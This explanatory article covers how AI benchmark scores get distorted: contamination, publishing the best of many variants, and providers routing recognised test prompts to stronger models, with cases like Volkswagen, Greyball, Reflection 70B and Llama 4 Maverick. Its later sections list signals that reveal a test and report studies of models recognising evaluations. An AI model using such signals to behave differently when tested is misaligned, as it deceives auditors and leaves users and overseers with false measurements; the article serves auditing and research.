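# How AI Benchmarks Can Be Recognised and Gamed, and How Held-Out and Refreshed Test Sets Help

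## What benchmark recognition is and why it distorts scores

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, made up of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to many models and compare the results, usually as the percentage that each model gets right. Benchmark recognition means telling, from any signal, that a request comes from such a test rather than from an ordinary user. It distorts scores only when the company that runs the model answers the recognised questions differently, for instance by passing them to a stronger model than its customers get. The published score, though correctly calculated, is then a poor guide to how the product performs for customers.

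These scores influence both research and marketing. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort images into categories, and that result set off the boom in deep learning, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. Companies now make benchmark results central to product launches. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of those models, and 231 different benchmarks in all.

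### What an outside tester can see

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, never have a copy of it. A provider runs the model on its own computers and answers requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Outside testers normally use the model the same way. They see their question, the answer and the model name the provider attached. That name is only the provider's claim, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest*, their work on auditing such services.

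The provider runs a file of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file private, so the developer is usually the provider too. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Baack and colleagues classed 35 of their 139 models as closed, 94 as open-weight and 10 as fully open-source. Open-weight models can still be expensive to run. The official guide for Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, gives 16 data-centre processors as the minimum for one standard configuration. Many users therefore rent such models from hosting companies, which are also providers and compete with one another. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that all sold the same open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

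A provider that wants to spend less on each answer can quantise the model, which means storing and running it at lower numerical precision. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) gives a typical case, in which each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16 and the model needs less memory. The loss of quality varies. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 88.9% of the questions on one benchmark correctly at 16 bits, 88.75% at 8 bits and 84.45% at 4 bits. The loss at 8 bits was small in that test, but Gao and colleagues found six lower-precision services for gpt-oss-120B that scored, on average, 5.5 points below the 16-bit ones on 500 mathematics problems. A cruder way to cut costs is to swap in a smaller model. Neither practice is dishonest if the provider discloses it, but without disclosure a customer who sees only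 text has little evidence of either.

### Why testers repeat the same questions

Developers' own announcements are hard to compare. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Outside organisations therefore run their own tests under constant conditions. The research institute Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings for all the models it evaluates. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes testing every model on one benchmark of programming tasks, 731 of them public, with the same setup. A panel is a set of test questions that testers give to models repeatedly to compare results across models and dates.

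The date of a benchmark score matters because providers change the models they serve, so a score from March may not apply in June. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions since the name became available to customers in May 2024. Many changes are harder to spot. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months, looking for statistical signs that the underlying system had changed. They found nine likely changes across 14 services hosted by Fireworks and 11 across 71 services hosted by Chutes.

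Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. Most published plenty of safety documents and test results, but none published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model being sold was the one described in the documents. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testers. A tester who wants to know what customers are getting today has to ask the questions again.

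A fixed, public panel of questions is best for comparing scores. If a model scores 80% in March and 74% in June on identical questions, the drop can't be due to harder questions. Publication lets other people check the answer key and rerun the test. But the same properties make the panel easy to recognise, since the provider can read it too. Wu and colleagues argue that a simple lookup list is enough for a provider to defeat any audit confined to a finite public set of questions. In their view, hiding the questions only delays the problem, because questions leak and a provider sees every question that a tester sends it.

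### Three routes to a misleading score

Recognition is one of several things that can go wrong with a benchmark score, and people often run them together.

The best-known source of distortion is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on web text, which can include public benchmarks. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a subtler problem that requires no leaked questions. A developer who knows what kind of task a benchmark contains can concentrate training on that kind and neglect the rest. Both problems affect the model's weights, so the tester and the customer get the same model, but its score overstates how well it will do on anything new.

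Selection works on the results instead. A developer tests many variants of a model and publishes the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented the practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers and the votes produce a rating for each model. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Any measured rating is part skill and part luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be a lucky one. In symbols, if $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the measured ratings of $N$ variants drawn from the same distribution, with $N$ at least 2, then

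$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

for every single variant $k$, as long as the ratings vary at all.

Singh and colleagues checked this by entering the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points above their true level by luck alone. Developers can gain more than that because real variants differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

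Conditional treatment happens later, while the provider is serving the model. The provider treats requests it recognises as tests differently from ordinary traffic (requests from users who are not testing anything). In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion. In their scenario, the provider flags likely audit questions and answers them with the advertised model or its saved answers, but uses a cheaper model for everyone else. Wu and colleagues describe nearly the same scheme and call it adaptive selective routing. Both papers present it as a threat model, meaning an account of what a dishonest provider could do.

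Only conditional treatment requires recognising the benchmark during the test. Contamination happens earlier, when test questions enter the training data, and selection happens afterwards, once the developer has the scores. The right defence depends on the problem. New questions defeat memorised answers, but they don't stop a developer from picking the best of 27 variants. A developer could also keep test questions out of its training data, submit a single model, and still mislead people by giving customers a different one.

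### How large the gap can be

A simple model shows how conditional treatment changes a score. Suppose the provider has a strong configuration with accuracy $a_H$ and a cheap one with accuracy $a_L$. It uses the strong configuration for requests it classifies as tests and the cheap one for the rest. It recognises a share $r$ of the panel's questions and mistakes a share $f$ of ordinary requests for tests.

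Of the panel's questions, then, a share $r$ earns the high accuracy and the remaining $1 - r$ earns the low one. The panel's score is

$$r\,a_H + (1 - r)\,a_L = a_L + r(a_H - a_L).$$

The same reasoning applies to ordinary users, with $f$ in place of $r$, so they get $a_L + f(a_H - a_L)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the published score and what users receive:

$$(r - f)(a_H - a_L).$$

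Suppose a provider has a strong configuration that gets 80% of questions right and a cheap one that gets 70%, and uses the strong one only when it thinks a question comes from a tester. If it recognises nine in ten of a panel's questions and almost never mistakes a user for a tester, it scores 79% on the panel, while users get about 70%. If a tester then brings an unfamiliar panel of equal difficulty and the provider recognises only one question in ten, its score drops to 71%, although its service has not changed.

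| Share of panel recognised ($r$) | Share of ordinary requests mistaken for tests ($f$) | Panel score | Users get | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 79% | 70% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | 71% | 70% | 1 point |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 79% | 72% | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | none |

The last row describes a provider that flips a coin for every request. Its customers may be getting less than they paid for, but the panel measures that shortfall correctly because it affects testers and users equally. The gap arises when the provider can tell testers from users.

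Technical faults can also lower a score without any benchmark recognition. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that several open-weight models scored differently when run through different providers. The reasons were often mundane, such as providers rejecting requests because of rate limits or cutting answers off early. A low score from one provider is therefore weak evidence of foul play.

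The formula also shows why a provider wouldn't need to identify test questions precisely. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a test, and the provider wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. It then runs the strong configuration on about 100 ordinary requests for every real test question. But 99% of ordinary traffic still goes to the cheap configuration, and users' accuracy rises only from 70% to 70.1%. Because a missed test question lowers the provider's score and a false alarm only uses a few extra seconds of computing, a provider bent on cheating would accept many false alarms to avoid missing test questions.

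The model assumes that the recognised questions are no easier or harder than the others. It also assumes that ordinary requests are about as difficult as the panel's questions, which is rarely true, so the 70% is best read as the score users would get if they asked questions like the panel's and the provider didn't recognise them. The gap is at most $a_H - a_L$ in any case. With the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the cheap configuration and the 16-bit version as the strong one, a provider that recognised 90% of that benchmark would gain about 4 points, or almost nothing if the cheap configuration were the 8-bit version.

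### Why a provider might do it

The obvious motive is to save money. Cai and colleagues give the example of a host that advertises the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-weight version, which needs far less hardware. Hosts of open-weight models face the most direct pressure to cut costs, because their rivals sell the same named model and customers can easily compare prices.

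Providers also have a commercial incentive to score well. Truong and colleagues argue that a high leaderboard position translates directly into market position, investment and regulatory attention. Abraham and Bucknall note that regulators increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves, so a provider under scrutiny has a reason to look good on the specific tests whose results the regulator reads.

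Some of the evidence on whether developers act on this motive is reassuring. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported for their own models on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the results of its own runs. Most matched closely, and systematic exaggeration was rare. This is good evidence that developers rarely make up scores or inflate them with generous settings. It is much weaker evidence on whether providers treat benchmark questions differently from other queries, because GPQA is public and a provider that recognised its questions would do equally well in its own run and in an independent one.

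### Panels that measure behaviour

Some panels measure safety or political bias rather than accuracy, recording how often a model helps with dangerous requests or which way its answers lean. Testers have the same reasons to repeat these panels as to repeat accuracy panels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

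The formula also applies to rates of behaviour. Suppose a provider's everyday configuration gives harmful help in 10% of trials and its cautious configuration does so in 2%. If the provider recognises 90% of a safety panel and switches to the cautious configuration each time, the measured rate is 2.8%, while the rate for users is 10%. Similarly, suppose a model leans 20 points to one side in ordinary use, on a political-bias scale where zero is balanced. If the provider recognises 90% of the bias panel and holds the model to zero on those items, the model scores 2.

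Cutting costs can change a model's behaviour as a side effect. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and its bias score worsened from 5.64 to 6.69. But a provider that wants to look safe or neutral does not need a second, more expensive model. A few lines of hidden instructions, added only when a request looks like a test, may be enough. A model can also learn during training to behave differently on prompts that resemble tests. The provider may then be serving everyone the same weights with the same instructions, and may not know that the model behaves differently when tested.

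## Documented cases of different behaviour under test

There is strong evidence that a carmaker, a ride-hailing company and a social network each changed its behaviour when it thought a regulator was looking. In the best-known language-model scandals, a developer either entered a special model in a test or gave testers access to a model that may not have been the one it advertised, and neither required software that could tell test questions from ordinary traffic.

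### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine that had to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a family of air pollutants. They concluded that they couldn't design one that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, so they used software to detect when a car was being tested, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. American regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays put, and the car follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised that sequence. The car met the standard during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emissions controls and the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in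 the United States.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were wrongly switching to test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the parts. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars as a software update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

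The official test could not have exposed any of this, because the cars passed it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road, and in March 2014 they published large discrepancies with the laboratory results. The discrepancies did not prove cheating, and Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars had been on sale since 2008, so the scheme ran for roughly six years before outsiders published a measurement that contradicted the official one.

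### Uber, Meta and the people doing the checking

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which recognised the test, Uber's Greyball tool recognised the people conducting it. In cities where Uber operated without approval, officials tried to hail rides to enforce the rules. According to Fortune (2017), Uber identified them by watching how people used the app, tracing credit-card numbers to institutions connected with the police, and drawing virtual boundaries around municipal offices. The officials then saw a fake version of the app with "ghost cars". Uber could also ignore or cancel their requests, or show them that no cars were available, according to a later Fortune (2017) report on an investigation in Portland, Oregon.

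The New York Times exposed Greyball in March 2017. Its article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, relies on four current and former Uber employees who supplied documents. Greyball was part of a wider programme, dating from 2014 or earlier, against people who Uber thought were misusing its service, and the company's legal team had approved it. A video from late 2014 shows Greyball being used against a Portland code enforcement inspector, but insiders did not publicly explain what had happened until more than two years later. Uber then banned the use of the tool against regulators. Portland imposed no fine.

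Meta's case is harder to classify. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were using searches of the Ad Library, Meta's public database of its advertisements, as a simple test of how well the company was tackling scams. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. Staff wrote in the documents that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable"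 for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did delete them, so users in Japan stopped seeing them too. Stone also claimed that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform, but this is true only if the searches return a fair sample of the advertisements on the platform. If there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them, deleting those 500 leaves the regulators with no scams in their search results but reduces the total by only 5%.

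Meta concentrated its cleaning on the part that regulators would inspect but, unlike Volkswagen, did not show regulators one thing and users another. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model on the test questions. Meta later came closer to conditional treatment when it made its systems rerun their enforcement checks on every advertisement that appeared in a new Ad Library search, so the search itself triggered the clean-up.

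Meta had a financial reason for this effort. It estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about 2 billion dollars, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Japan did not impose the requirement, and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other countries, though Stone disputes that the company has tried to stall regulation. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, treat the episode as a warning for audits of AI systems, because a company that can see an auditor's queries can limit its fixes to what those queries cover.

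### A benchmark that bans detection

At least one AI benchmark, MLPerf, has a rule against this. MLPerf measures how fast hardware and software run trained models, and companies submit their own systems to it. Version 0.5 of its inference rules (MLPerf, 2019) has a section titled "Benchmark detection is not allowed", which reads in full, "The framework and system should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks." Entrants also may not build information about the test data into their systems or store queries and answers for reuse. Outside one test scenario, they may not use techniques that speed up a test of fixed length but would not help a service that runs for months.

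A ban shows that the benchmark's designers took the possibility of these things seriously, though it doesn't prove that anyone had done them. The designers also gave themselves ways to check. The 2019 rules require entrants to publish the source code of their benchmark implementations. MLPerf's general submission rules also provide for code inspection and compliance testing, and Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, gives auditors the discretion to examine anything that looks suspicious. Someone who tests a language model through an API could write the same rule into their benchmark, but they would have no comparable right to inspect the provider's code to see whether it complied.

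### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B with extra training. He called it the best open-source model in the world. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then found that it did worse than the Llama model it came from, as The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports. Shumer blamed a faulty upload of the weights and gave selected people access to a privately hosted version. Artificial Analysis got better results when it repeated its test on the private version, but it couldn't confirm which model it had tested. When new weights appeared, they scored well below the private version.

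Some users believed this was because the private service was passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the rival company Anthropic. Commenters on gileneo's *Report*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed to the way the service split text into tokens, to hidden instructions that users had extracted from it, and to questions that seemed to make it identify itself as Claude. Another commenter replied that this evidence came from a broken third-party connection and that nobody could reproduce it.

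A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the service, published his own account. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he denied any use of Claude but conceded that some of the odd behaviour was reproducible. He also found a bug in the evaluation code that had inflated some results. The score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on the easier GSM8K fell from 99.2% to 95.22%, while two other scores rose slightly. Critics remained unconvinced, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to call itself Claude, which would have made the earlier behaviour look innocent.

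Which model the private service ran is therefore still in dispute. The users' evidence makes it reasonable to suspect substitution, and Chaudhary's denial is weak evidence against it because he had an obvious interest in the answer. But even if the suspicion is correct, the service didn't need to recognise benchmark questions, since Shumer had chosen who got access and everyone who used it could have been getting the same wrong model. The affair came to light quickly because anyone could download the weights and compare them with the service, which people outside the company can't do with a closed-weight model.

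### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the performance and price of Llama 4 Maverick by citing a rating of 1417 on the voting site Chatbot Arena. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes on his weblog, said the rating came from "an experimental chat version". The version people could download was a different one.

Meta had tuned the Arena entry to please human readers. LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and promised to change LMArena's own policies. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version came 32nd, according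 to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not explicitly forbid customised versions and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name. A careful reader of the launch announcement could have noticed that the versions were different. Still, a rating is useful to customers only if it is for the model they are offered, and few readers would have guessed how much the two versions differed.

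The problem may have gone beyond the Arena. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account deserves some caution because he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but he was a senior insider and the Arena entry fits what he described. This is also substitution, because Meta submitted the model itself and so knew which test it was entering, without needing software to detect whether a prompt came from a tester.

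### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Maverick was the publicly visible part of a larger testing effort. Singh and colleagues, who counted Meta's 27 private variants, assembled records of about 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. They looked for private variants by sampling comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. In that period, they found 10 from Google, another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and none from academic laboratories.

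The main dispute is over how much a developer gains by publishing only its best rating. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Both figures can't describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

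The 50-point and 11-point gains differ so much because they reflect different spreads in the variants' ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 20 variants lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 lies about 2.25 above, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 5 points if each variant collected 3,000 votes, but 27 points requires real differences in how much voters like the variants.

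LMArena is right that later votes will pull down a model's rating if it was high because of a lucky run of votes. It has said it will mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Real differences between variants will remain, which LMArena regards as a benefit because the developer has found its best model. That is a fair point as long as the developer releases the winning variant, but with Maverick, Meta released a different one.

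Singh and colleagues also object that each comparison gives the providers the visitor's prompt, which they can train on. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this result doesn't carry over to votes by people, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. This objection limits what the result shows about the Arena, but it would be surprising if training on visitors' real prompts gave no advantage there.

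Neither side is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the practice was fair. Singh and colleagues believe that only some providers knew they could test many variants, whereas LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Whoever is right, testing many variants is a form of selection and doesn't depend on models recognising prompts.

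### The missing case

| Case | What gave the test away | What changed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Published driving sequence, later also the steering angle | Emissions controls | Road measurements, then an admission |
| Uber's Greyball | Officials' cards, locations and use of the app | Which cars they saw and whether they got a ride | Employees and internal documents |
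| Meta's Ad Library | Keywords that regulators searched for | Advertisements that those searches would find | Internal documents |
| Reflection 70B | Nothing: the developer granted access | Possibly the model behind the service | Comparison with the public weights |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nothing: Meta entered the model itself | Which version of the model took the test | Meta's own wording, then a test of the released version |
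| Private Arena variants | Nothing: providers entered the models themselves | Which score became public | Analysis of Arena comparisons |

None of the three language-model cases proves that a provider has spotted benchmark prompts in its traffic and sent them to a better configuration. Both Cai et al. and Wu et al. describe that scheme only as a threat model. Godinot et al. used Meta's advertisements as their real example of a company exploiting an auditor's queries. Researchers have carefully worked out how benchmark prompts could be rerouted, but on this evidence nobody has shown that a language-model provider does it.

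The lack of a proven case is more reassuring the more likely it is that such a scheme would have been exposed by now. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that at least one large provider does this at 30%. If the scheme would have had a 90% chance of being exposed by now, the lack of a proven case should lower their estimate to about 4%. If the chance of exposure was only 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 28%.

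Exposure seems fairly unlikely. Volkswagen's scheme lasted for years even though anyone with the right equipment could measure the cars' emissions on public roads. Uber and Meta were exposed because insiders talked or documents became public, which a tester cannot arrange. The manipulation can also be very small. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, a company can change two answers to hide a one-percentage-point difference in how often the groups get a favourable decision.

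On the other hand, people test language models constantly and tend to notice when one performs much worse than its reputation. They became suspicious of Reflection 70B within days. A host that served a much weaker version of a well-known open-weight model to everyone except testers would run a similar risk, because its customers could run the real weights elsewhere and compare. The lack of a proven case is therefore decent evidence against crude, long-running schemes of that sort. It is much weaker evidence against schemes involving closed-weight models, which customers can't run elsewhere to compare, or a provider whose cheap configuration is only a point or two worse than its best.

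## How a test question can be recognised

A provider can recognise a test question from its text or from the way it arrives. Most of the signals are side effects of good testing practice, such as publishing the questions or keeping conditions constant. The model can also detect some of these signals without anyone at the provider intending it to. Researchers have far more evidence of this than of deliberate recognition by providers.

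### Signals in the question and its delivery

Each signal has its own remedy, which may do nothing about the others.

| Signal | What removes it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Wording already published | Private or newly written questions | A new account |
| Similarity to published questions | Questions written from scratch | Rewording the old ones |
| Typical form of a test question | Questions modelled on real requests | Private or refreshed questions in the old format |
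| Account and network details | Access that doesn't point to the tester | Any change to the questions |
| Fixed settings | Common default settings, or varied ones | Any change to the questions |
| Bursts or regular timing | Requests spread out irregularly | Any change to the questions |

The easiest way to recognise a test question is by its published wording. A provider can compare incoming requests with a public set of test questions, much as Volkswagen's software compared a car's speed with a published driving sequence. False alarms are rare because few customers send a benchmark question word for word. Keeping the questions private prevents this matching only until the tester first sends them, because the provider then has the wording.

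An exact comparison misses a public question that has been reworded. But the new version usually keeps the same facts, numbers and reasoning steps, so a provider that also compares meaning could still link it to the original. To remove the similarity, a tester has to write a question about something else.

Even an entirely new question may look like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) identified several features that give tests away. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) summarises them as evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. A private exam with lettered options and strict instructions about the answer format still looks like an exam, even if its questions have never leaked. These features cause more false alarms than a word-for-word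 match, because some customers send homework and others have software that sends neatly formatted requests.

The other three signals are independent of the question's content. Uber's Greyball tool identified officials partly by their credit cards, and a model provider likewise knows who pays for an account and where its requests come from. If a research institute tests a model under its own name, the provider can recognise every request, even when the questions are new.

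Fixed settings are harder for testers to give up, because constant conditions make scores comparable. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, describes using one fixed system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) for most capability tests, so that others could reproduce them, and setting the reasoning limit to the maximum. If an outside tester did the same through an API, thousands of requests would share an unusual opening and unusual settings. Varying the settings would hide the pattern but add noise to the scores. The service's defaults may be a better choice, since many ordinary customers use them too.

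Timing can also reveal a test. A tester who sends 731 programming tasks in an afternoon and then stops does not look like a typical customer. Chauvin and colleagues sent queries every hour because they needed regular measurements to date changes in the models, but a provider looking for auditors could have noticed this unusual pattern.

### The benchmark-evasion threat model

Cai and colleagues, who list benchmark evasion among several ways to cheat an audit, start from an auditor who sends prompts to a service and checks whether the answers match those of the advertised model. Let $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that a cheaper substitute does. If $K$ is the set of prompts that the provider recognises, an evading service answers according to

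$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } K, \\ P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An auditor whose prompts all fall within $K$ sees only the advertised model. Repeating the audit makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate for the wrong model, so the auditor needs at least some prompts outside $K$.

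The same method would defeat other checks. People often ask a service which model it is, and a provider can anticipate that question as easily as a published benchmark item. Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. These are usually better evidence of a model's identity than the text alone, but Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could return genuine log probabilities for the requests it recognises.

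They also describe a provider that swaps models at random, but less often when the pattern of requests suggests an audit. Such a provider could react to repeated prompts even if it had never seen them before the test, so private questions alone would not protect a tester who sends each one many times.

### When the model does the recognising

In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was searching a set of documents for a fact when it wrote that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this ability to tell tests from real use.

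A model normally receives only the text of a request and any instructions that come with it. It has no information about the credit card behind the account or the thousand similar requests that arrived in the same minute. Disguising the account therefore doesn't affect evaluation awareness, but making the questions more like real use might reduce it.

To measure the ability, researchers usually show a model transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and ask it which is which. They put several differently worded questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of them to which the model answers "test". They then summarise the scores with a number called AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of tests caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold for calling something a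 test changes. The area under it has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{test}} > S_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{test}} = S_{\text{real}}).$$

Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible test-real pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

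The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if the question raises a model's score for every transcript by the same amount. This is useful because asking a model whether it is looking at a test could easily raise its scores.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

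Li and colleagues then built an updated benchmark of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and tried it on 12 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better in all three closed-weight families. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4 over 11 months. Anthropic's scores rose the most, by 0.13, but this compares Haiku, the company's small model, with Opus, a much larger one, so some of the rise probably reflects size rather than date.

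### Why the measurements need care

Li and colleagues found that a model's score at telling tests from real use depends partly on which model wrote the replies in the real conversations. They took real coding sessions from six models and had each model judge all the sessions. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A benchmark that draws its real conversations mostly from Claude will therefore make any judge look better at spotting tests than one that draws them from Gemini. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family, or a statistical correction if there are too few.

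Results also depend on the wording of the question put to the model. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately, which raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. Asking who benefits from the exchange was useful with five of six judges but no better than guessing with GPT-5.4. A difference of 0.08 is larger than the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so the rise from 0.83 in Needham and colleagues' study to 0.89 in the newer one is not good evidence of progress.

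Some benchmarks are easier to recognise than others. Li and colleagues broke down the scores of three leading judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 13 benchmarks. Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model plays the user to probe another, was the hardest to recognise, but the average score on it was still about 0.83. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and all three judges classed every item from it as a test, whichever question the researchers asked.

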